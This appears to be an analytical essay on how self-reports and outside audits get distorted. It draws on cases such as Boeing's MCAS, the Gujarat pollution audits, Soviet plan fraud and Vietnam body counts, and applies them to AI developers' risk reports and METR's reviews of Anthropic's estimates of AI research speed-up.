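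In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. Some of the authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

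In 2013, Boeing staff met to discuss how to describe the MCAS software. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said they agreed never to talk about MCAS outside the company. Minutes show that an authorized representative accepted a plan to use the name internally and treat MCAS as an addition to an existing function.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016 and let it act at lower speeds. The same year, an authorized representative, whose job was to represent the FAA, asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as later happened in the crashes. His colleagues dismissed some of his concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

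The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorized representatives who replied reported possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors the committee identified. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, similarly concluded in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough.

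These figures don't show that pressure kept this representative quiet. He may have thought of himself as a Boeing engineer who had raised a technical question with other engineers and got an answer, which would fit Moore and colleagues' theory better than Tirole's.

The FAA's own staff did not always make up for this. Plane & Pilot reports that the committee criticised the agency for deciding in Boeing's favour after its own inspectors had recommended otherwise. But some of the failure was simply that information did not reach the people who needed it. An earlier inspector general's report, from 2020, found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the agency a formal document explaining the change.

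The aircraft had passed the required checks, and DeFazio complained that it was "compliant and not safe". This is a very good example of Power's argument, but investigators chose the case because two aircraft had crashed. Delegation doesn't always end like this. Company employees have approved parts of American aircraft for decades, and flying has become much safer in that time. An authorized representative is also closer to the company than most outside evaluators of AI, who have a different employer. The comparison is stronger for embedded evaluators, who work every day beside the people they assess.

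### Changing the auditors' terms in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment tested how much better outside checkers would do on other terms, which case histories can't establish.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors have to renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years running, and can lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

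The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently reported readings they had never taken.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the ordinary arrangement and randomly chose 233 for new terms in 2009 and 2010:

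- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

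Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary arrangement, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

| | Ordinary terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
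| False reports of compliance | About 29% | About 5% |

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the ordinary terms, auditors had usually placed the false readings just under the limit, where they wouldn't attract attention. For fine dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

Firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked on the new terms. The difference therefore did not arise simply because the new scheme attracted more honest auditors.

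The plants on new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it was at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is consistent with how the regulator punished plants. It seldom took its harshest measures over small breaches, but threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants on ordinary terms strongly influence the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11.

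### Why the four changes belong together

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed. Some would probably do little alone.

Suppose an auditor can expect nine more contracts from a plant after a lenient report but only six after a harsh one. If a regulator assigns the auditors, the auditor can expect nine either way. Re-checkers examine one report in five, and an auditor whom they catch in a false report loses all future work. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives combine:

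| Arrangement | Expected contracts after an honest, harsh report | Expected contracts after a false, lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses, no re-checks | 6 | 9 |
| Plant chooses, with re-checks | 6 | 7.2 |
| Regulator assigns, no re-checks | 9 | 9 |
| Regulator assigns, with re-checks | 9 | 7.2 |

The auditor does best by reporting honestly only in the last row, which combines re-checks with assignment. With re-checks alone, the auditor still does better by pleasing the plant. Assignment alone gives the auditor no reason to prefer either an honest report or one that pleases the plant, and making up readings is cheaper than taking them. The fee must also cover the cost of taking the measurements, or the auditor won't take them.

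The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants on new terms had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so this estimate assumes that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued.

They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. It lasted only two years, and they warn that the re-checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors, as Tirole would have expected.

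### What an AI re-check could measure

In Gujarat, the auditor and the re-checker measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology, and the law set a limit on it. But two competent evaluators of an AI model can honestly disagree about how much it helps with pathogens, because one wrote better prompts or graded the answers more strictly. If the re-check gives a higher score, the original evaluator may have been biased or just less skilled. Nobody has defined the line between "minor" and "meaningful" help as precisely as the law defines the limit on dust.

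This makes it risky to pay evaluators for accuracy. An evaluator who earns more by agreeing with a second evaluator has a reason to guess what the second one will think, which is the yes-man problem again. The bonus worked in Gujarat because taking the measurement was a good way to predict the re-check.

Re-checks should work better on narrower questions, such as whether a report's scores match the logs. They would not establish how dangerous the model is, but they would expose much of the softening that a team lead or a friendly evaluator could otherwise introduce unnoticed.

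Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and they need time to learn each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client takes a lot of effort, but Tirole's model implies that longer assignments give collusion more time to develop. A workable compromise might be for a regulator or a common fund to choose the evaluator from a short approved list, pay the fee, and change the evaluator every few years. The developer would then no longer be able to reward a lenient report with more work, though it could still offer jobs or better access.

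Honest reports changed what the dirtiest plants did because the regulator could shut those plants down. The fines under California's SB 53 are small compared with the value of a major launch, so honest reports about AI models might have less effect on what developers do.

The Gujarat experiment is also a better test of Tirole's theory than of moral seduction, because an auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it, while an evaluator who sincerely comes to share a developer's optimism may not respond to the same incentives. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that people who depend on a client are unlikely to be impartial. The experiment doesn't refute this, because random assignment and central payment removed much of the dependence. But it counts against the stronger claim that outside checkers will serve the company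 whatever anyone does, since the same audit firms reported much more truthfully when the plants no longer chose or paid them.

The new terms only partly fixed the problem. Auditors working under them still placed 39% of their dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Outside checkers do get captured, and how badly depends heavily on the terms they work under. So a reader who sees that an outside evaluator has approved an AI developer's report should ask who chose the evaluator, who paid, and whether anyone else could repeat the work.

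## How large the distortion is in historical cases, and how it is measured

The researchers in Gujarat found out how many audit readings were false by sending someone to measure the same pollution again. Hardly anyone has done this for reports within governments, armies and large companies, so historians and economists have had to rely on other evidence of the truth, such as secret files or satellite pictures. Their estimates of the distortion range from errors that barely changed a national total to a claim that nearly doubled one.

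### Soviet factories in the archives

Soviet planners gave every factory and farm a production quota. A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short usually lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. Many directors hid shortfalls by reporting goods that did not exist, known as *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

For decades, Western scholars could study false reporting by Soviet managers only through censored newspapers and interviews with emigrants, who tended to say that small lies were widespread but large ones were too dangerous. Researchers later gained access to files from the courts and the Communist Party's own investigators. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) uses these files to study 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases that party investigators confirmed between 1943 and 1962.

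The frauds in these files were larger than the emigrants had suggested. In the 39 cases with a usable figure, the shortfall that the manager hid averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations. Some very large frauds pull up the second average, and the median was about 16%. These numbers are rough because there are so few cases.

At a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, a small false report led to a larger one. On 31 August 1943 the factory told Moscow that it had completed the month's plan, but it didn't finish until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to do. Instead of exposing the shortfall, the regional party secretary told the director to make it up within five days, and on 2 October the factory reported that it had slightly exceeded the plan. Four days later the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in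 a national competition. Harrison thinks the prize probably gave the scheme away, because the workers knew they hadn't earned it and began to grumble.

Other schemes left no contradiction in the paperwork for an auditor to find. In November 1960, officials in a rural Ukrainian district gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state paid 340 rubles a ton, and the farms agreed to buy the potatoes back at 700 rubles a ton if they failed to deliver. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms paid. They lost 720,000 rubles, and the workers who were supposed to eat the potatoes went hungry. But the farms' records showed they had met the plan, and the buying office's showed it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned profit.

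### How often Soviet managers were caught

During a national campaign against padding that began in October 1946, the courts held just 160 trials in nine months, in a country with tens of thousands of factories and farms. They usually sent offenders to prison, and they sentenced four people to death.

In ordinary times the party was far more lenient. About four in five of the cases its investigators confirmed ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, and prosecution was considered in only one in seven. The penalties had no visible relationship to the size of the fraud. Harrison suggests that experienced managers were hard to replace, and that leaders sometimes preferred a false report to admitting that the plan had been impossible.

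He also tries to estimate how many frauds the files miss. In surveys of scientists, 2% admitted fabricating data and 34% admitted lesser misconduct, which is 17 minor offenders for each major one. If Soviet managers were similar, the calculation goes like this:

1. Suppose that about one in 20 of the frauds in the files was minor, so there are 19 major frauds for each minor one.
2. Suppose the authorities caught a third of all major frauds. Behind those 19 there were really 57.
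3. There were 17 times as many minor frauds, or 969.
4. The authorities caught one of the 969, or about one in a thousand.

Soviet managers may not have lied in the same proportions as scientists, and the one-third figure is only an assumption. But even if either guess were several times too high or too low, the true number of small frauds would still be very large.

Harrison thinks plan fraud probably didn't bias the Soviet Union's growth figures over decades, though it could have distorted single years. A factory that borrows output from next month has to subtract it later, and if managers exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the growth rate is still correct. The risk of distortion was greatest around 1960, when frauds became more common and larger. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised to match American meat consumption, and the party chief of Riazan province made a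 spectacular pledge to help. His province slaughtered its herds and counted some meat more than once, and other regions copied its promises. The scheme collapsed when meat failed to appear in the shops, and the party chief shot himself.

### A harvest that shrank on paper

Sometimes a government corrects its own figures. In December 1958 the Chinese Communist Party announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost twice the previous year's. In August 1959 it lowered this to 250 million. Later official statistics put the harvest at about 200 million, which makes the first figure nearly 90% too high.

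Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. In its first year, local officials competed to report record grain yields, and those who reported ordinary ones risked being accused of disloyalty. The state then took grain from the villages to feed the cities and to export.

| Year | Grain harvested | Grain the state took | Share taken | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
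| 1957 | 195 | 48 | 25% | 147 |
| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 29% | 141 |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 40% | 103 |
| 1960 | 144 | 51 | 35% | 93 |

(Amounts are in millions of tonnes and come from later official statistics. The state sold some of the grain back to the countryside.)

China's government claimed a grain harvest of 270 million tonnes for 1959. It took 67 million tonnes from farmers, which was a quarter of the claimed harvest, the same share as it took in 1957, but 40% of the actual harvest. Most estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed lie between 15 and 45 million.

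The corrected figures also come from officials, and nobody can now check them against the 1958 crop itself. Later statisticians had less reason to exaggerate, so their number is probably much closer to the truth. It is harder to show that false reports caused the excessive procurement. Some economists argue that the government based each region's quota on past harvests and couldn't lower it quickly when output fell. In that case, it would have taken too much even if every official had reported honestly.

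Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, proposed that some provinces gave up much more grain than others because of their leaders' career incentives. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, quotes a summary of the party's top ranks: a Politburo of about 20, then the full members of the Central Committee, then its alternate members. Veterans of the revolution filled most of the Politburo, so a full member without that background had little hope of rising further. An alternate member could still hope to become a full member, so had more reason to impress Mao. Kung and Chen reported that procurement was about 3% more excessive in provinces led by alternate members, and that rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate.

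Those two numbers no longer deserve much weight. The editors of the journal that published them warned, in the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023), that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, according to the two economists, so nobody can settle the matter by repeating the calculation. (Harrison, in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, by contrast, offers his data and code for anyone to check.)

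Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, revisited the question by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, since they should have been much alike in other ways. The gap in procurement between these officials was three times the gap between the two ranks in general. This makes the career explanation more plausible, but it still shows only how much grain leaders took, and a leader could take too much without lying about the harvest.

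### What the generals said afterwards

The American army judged its progress in the Vietnam War partly by the *body count*, the number of enemy soldiers its units reported killing. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, later asked his former colleagues how honest those reports had been. According to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, he sent 60 questions to 173 army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. The bookseller World of Books gives the response rate as 67%.

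History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that nearly two-thirds of the generals who replied to Kinnard's survey said the body count was "often inflated". One wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to keep their commands. Even if every general who didn't reply thought the counts were honest, more than 40% of all those Kinnard wrote to thought they were often inflated.

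A survey can capture things that nobody wrote down, but these generals were remembering a war their side had lost, and their subordinates had done most of the counting. The word "often" also doesn't show how large the exaggeration was. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that the total was probably wrong by no more than 15% or 20%. Artillery and bombing accounted for more of the reported deaths than small infantry patrols did, and officers estimated deaths from artillery and bombing more cautiously. Units also missed enemy soldiers who died out of sight, which would have offset some of the exaggeration.

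Both accounts could be right. If many units inflated their counts while others missed bodies, the commander in Saigon could have had a fairly accurate total but little idea which units were fighting well.

The estimates of remaining enemy strength were probably further from the truth. In 1967 the military headquarters in Saigon put it at just under 300,000, while CIA analysts, working partly from captured documents, thought it was closer to 500,000. Much of the difference came from part-time village militia, whom the military wanted to leave out because they were poorly armed. That August the deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that a total above 420,000 would lead reporters to a gloomy conclusion, whatever explanation the army gave. The CIA gave way, and the official estimate in November excluded the militia. Less than three months later, the enemy attacked cities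 across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, on a scale that shocked the American public.

The officers could keep the total down by choosing whom to count, without inventing any figures, and they had a respectable argument for their choice. Whether they believed it is still in dispute. The broadcaster CBS accused the command of a conspiracy in 1982, and the command's former head, General William Westmoreland, sued for libel but settled before the jury reached a verdict. An AI developer that decides which test runs to count makes a similar choice, and a later reader of its report could find it just as hard to tell whether the developer used its judgement or chose what was convenient.

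### Checking growth by satellite

Satellite images of night-time light can be used to check the economic growth that governments report, because real economic activity tends to produce more light and a statistics office can't edit the images. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this method to compare autocracies with democracies.

Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with a 3% increase in reported GDP in democracies and a 4% increase in autocracies. If light follows the real economy equally closely in both, the autocracies have overstated their growth by a third. Those figures are invented, but Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. On average, an autocracy that reports 5.4% growth has really achieved about 4%. If it did this every year for 20 years, its reported economy would end up about 30% too large.

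Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an early version of the study, still found the gap after allowing for many possible differences between autocracies and democracies that could affect how closely light follows the economy, such as different industries, weaker statistics offices or fewer homes with electricity. He also found that the gap was wider when a government had more reason to exaggerate: in years of low growth, before elections, and after the country had become ineligible for foreign aid and no longer gained anything by looking poor.

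In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, he said that the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies did not inflate their figures for international trade, which outsiders can check. This is what one would expect if governments lie only when they are unlikely to be caught. But a government that really does spend heavily on soldiers and office buildings would also seem to exaggerate, because that spending may raise GDP more than it raises the amount of light visible at night. A burst of spending before an election could produce the same pattern. It is harder to see why spending would rise just because a country has lost its right to aid, so exaggeration probably better explains at least part of the gap.

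The 35% is an average, so it can't show whether a particular government lied. It also measures the total gap between the economy and the published figure. Local officials may have deceived the leader, or the leader may have known the truth and published a more favorable figure. Data on light can't distinguish between these cases, although they would require quite different remedies.

### What came out when an auditor collapsed

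Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies until the Enron scandal destroyed it. From late 2001 its clients had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron. Journalists and investors who profit from falling share prices also searched these companies for the next scandal. Other companies got less of this attention.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated the collapse as a *natural experiment*, an event that changes conditions for some companies and not others, much as a researcher might have done deliberately. They wanted to know what share of fraud comes to light in normal times. Their reasoning, for frauds that auditors helped to reveal, goes as follows:

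1. They compared 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not.
2. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. There were 21. Their published result implies that seven of these were at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies.
3. That is 1.98% of the former Andersen clients and 0.58% of the others.
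4. They assume that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. The true rate was then 1.98% in both.
5. Ordinary scrutiny had therefore caught 0.58 out of every 1.98 frauds, or about 29%.

They repeated this with three other measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Share caught in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors helped to reveal | 21 | 29% |
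| Corrections to published accounts, other than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Lawsuits by shareholders alleging fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most. A new auditor is likely to notice false accounts but may be unable to tell, for example, that a client is fixing prices with a competitor. Combining the first two measures gives a detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If those companies were a third of all the large companies committing securities fraud, the total was about 10%.

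The two assumptions in the fourth step could bias the estimate in opposite directions. If the extra scrutiny missed some fraud at the former Andersen clients, even more fraud stays hidden in normal times than the estimate suggests. But if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, the estimate overstates how much stays hidden. If fraud had been twice as common among them, the estimated share of fraud that comes to light in normal times would rise from 29% to 59%. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of such a difference on any of eight measures for 1998 to 2000. They also repeated the comparison for frauds that came to light from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no clear difference between former Andersen clients and other companies.

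The small number of frauds is another weakness. If two of the seven at former Andersen clients had stayed hidden, the result would have been 41% instead of 29%, though corrections to accounts, which were much more numerous, gave a similar answer. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one in seven large companies was committing one, so the figures have changed somewhat. "Fraud" here also includes allegations that companies settled out of court, where nobody proved that the falsehood was deliberate.

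Even so, the main finding that most of this misconduct stayed hidden from outsiders in normal times probably holds. A clean record at an American company in those years was therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looked. Based on the estimates for shareholder fraud, a company with no revealed fraud still had about a 7% chance of committing it.

### Disasters and hindsight

People study the Great Leap Forward and the loss of *Challenger* because both ended in disaster, which limits their value as evidence. Looking only at disasters can also make ignored warnings seem like better predictors than they were.

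Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 projects, of which 20 end in disaster. Staff gave warnings on 18 of those 20, and on 196 of the 980 that turned out fine. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find a warning in 90% of them, and will wonder how the managers could have ignored it. But the managers received 214 warnings, and only 18 of them, about 8%, came before a disaster. The managers may still have been wrong to go ahead, since an 8% chance of disaster can be far too high, but disaster was much less likely after a warning than it looks to the investigator.

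Knowing the outcome makes this worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than the others did, and thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant. An accident investigator reading old memos also knows the outcome, and is open to much the same bias.

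The Soviet archives contain only the frauds that somebody caught, which were probably larger than the rest. Their average size, 22% to 25% of the plan, is therefore likely to be higher than the average for all padding, and the number of recorded cases is far below the true number.

Organisations whose staff report honestly are largely missing from this literature, because they produce no scandal that would lead a court or commission to collect their papers. The night-lights study, the Andersen study and the Gujarat experiment partly avoid this problem. They didn't select their cases for having suffered a disaster, so they are a better guide to an ordinary organisation than the famine is. All three found substantial distortion, but they also found honest reporting. Autocracies gave reasonable trade figures, and about nine in ten large American companies were not committing securities fraud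 in a given year.

### How an AI developer differs

The distortion tended to be worst where a person's career depended on a figure that others couldn't easily check. Superiors often made it worse because they benefited from the same figure. The party secretary in Chelyabinsk protected the tank factory, and the officials who should have supervised the potato deliveries organised the fraud. In the pathogen example, the team lead's manager might be just as glad as the lead to read that the model gives "minor" help.

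An AI developer can't punish bad news as severely as the Soviet and Chinese governments did. The Soviet state executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because their findings were unsatisfactory, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. In 1959 Mao dismissed his defence minister for criticising the Great Leap Forward, which discouraged other officials from reporting shortages. A researcher at an AI developer who reports bad news risks losing her job and perhaps some valuable shares. But she also risks much less by softening a report than a Soviet manager did during a crackdown, so her incentives don't obviously favour honesty.

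An AI researcher can also change employers more easily than a Soviet manager could. The manager could look for work in another ministry, but there was only one party, and expulsion from it ended a career. A good researcher can probably find another job within months, which makes it safer to insist on an unwelcome finding. But the most worried people may resign instead of continuing to argue, leaving colleagues who worry less to write the reports.

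The press can report freely on AI developers and does so eagerly, whereas Soviet and Chinese newspapers could not have exposed false harvest figures without permission. But reporters also followed the Vietnam War closely, and Abrams objected to the higher estimate of enemy strength because of what they would write about it. Press attention makes lying riskier, but it also gives people another reason to want a lower number.

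The companies in the Andersen study are the closest comparison to AI developers. Their employees could resign, journalists could investigate them, and nobody faced execution for reporting a loss. About a tenth of the companies still seem to have been committing securities fraud in an average year, which suggests that these freedoms reduce distortion without removing it. Auditors also checked the companies' accounts, and their regulator had long experience of false accounting. AI developers have few comparable checks on their safety claims.

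Some of the worst Soviet frauds eventually came to light because people noticed meat shortages. A false claim about an AI model's safety may not have effects that visible for years.

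## AI developers' reports set beside outside reviews

A few outside organisations have examined matters that an AI developer had also reported on, so readers can compare the two accounts. METR has done most of this work. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for the work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens (credit for running them). If the two accounts differ, the developer may have distorted its report, but both organisations may also be honestly unsure about the same evidence, or may be using the same name for different measurements.

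### A survey too weak for its conclusion

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The most capable model it considered was Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how badly people judge such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

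The miscount probably mattered less than the small size of the sample. If a company asks ten employees whether a model could do their job, and all ten seem to say no, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If one of the ten never answered, that limit rises only to 28%. If a hundred people were asked and all said no, it would be 3%. The mistake seems to have favoured Anthropic, but one mistake doesn't establish a tendency, and a tired analyst could easily have made it.

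METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign since the model's release that it had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had given readers little reason to believe it. This looks more like weak analysis than concealment, especially since, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a private supplement that included an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research.

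METR wrote one review of the original text and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommends the first review to readers. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. Reviewing both versions preserves a record of what the developer wrote before anybody objected. If METR had reviewed only the corrected text, Anthropic would have looked more careful than it was.

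### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The company treats "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as a warning sign. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic publicly said this had not happened, but that it was less confident than before. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reason was that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative.

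METR read the private version of the report as well as the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an article on a consultancy's blog, compares the two:

- In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".
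- METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

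The public sentence was accurate but incomplete. The estimate of 1.97 was below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower still. But suppose Anthropic's best guess was 1.8 after allowing for the estimate being too high, and that such guesses fall within 0.3 of the truth about two times in three. There would then be a 25% chance that the factor was 2 or more. A reader who saw only "not yet" would probably have thought that chance was much lower.

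The people who drafted the private report wrote this doubt down, and at least 200 employees were due to receive that version, so the doubt was not lost inside the reporting line. Anthropic left it out of what it told the public. Secrecy could explain why Anthropic left out the exact figures, but it doesn't explain the missing doubt well, since a competitor would learn very little from knowing that Anthropic wasn't sure.

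Anthropic also had a reason to prefer "not yet". It must get an outside review if it crosses the threshold and a second condition also holds. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it also plans to have made its AI harder to steal by that point and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. So Anthropic probably softened the wording slightly.

On the other hand, METR's staff had begun work at Anthropic two days before the report came out. A company trying to hide the private wording would be unlikely to have shown it to an evaluator who planned to write about it, even with a right to redact what the evaluator published. The public still had to wait twelve weeks for METR's review.

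### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, headcounts and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given access to them.

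The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It worked roughly like this:

1. METR gave each model a date. For an unreleased model, this was the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it.
2. It estimated how quickly scores had risen up to October 2025, and how quickly they had risen since.
3. It divided the second rate by the first, which gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

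At that rate, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A factor of 1.4 is well short of a doubling, so the choice of comparison matters at least as much as the statistical error.

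Overall, METR judged that where tasks were well specified, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the rate of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest.

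METR does not seem to have been looking for an alarming answer. Its team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. That argument was much harder for an outsider to sustain with access to the unreleased models.

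The access also made METR depend on Anthropic's help. Two Anthropic researchers met the team often, collected data for it and commented on its work, and METR analysed much of the data with tokens that Anthropic supplied. METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detail, so it could have reached a different conclusion after a shorter visit. Its conclusions were therefore less independent than those of someone who measures pollution at the outlet with their own equipment, though none of this shows that METR was biased.

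*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a less thorough METR review, based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. A reviewer who sees only the internal report can find a bad argument in it but will usually miss a test result that its drafters left out.

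METR had better material to work from when it reviewed an earlier, pilot report in October 2025. Anthropic gave METR a draft critique by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, along with sample data from earlier tests. An outside reviewer with the internal critics' draft can at least check whether the final report addresses their objections.

### Different numbers for different questions

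Several figures for the speed-up were in circulation by November, and they look more contradictory than they are.

| Source | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | Speed-up of research by mid-July | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, private report | The same | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR, using the private report | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
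| METR, Anthropic's models only | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | The same | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | How much faster they did their own work in October | About 12 |

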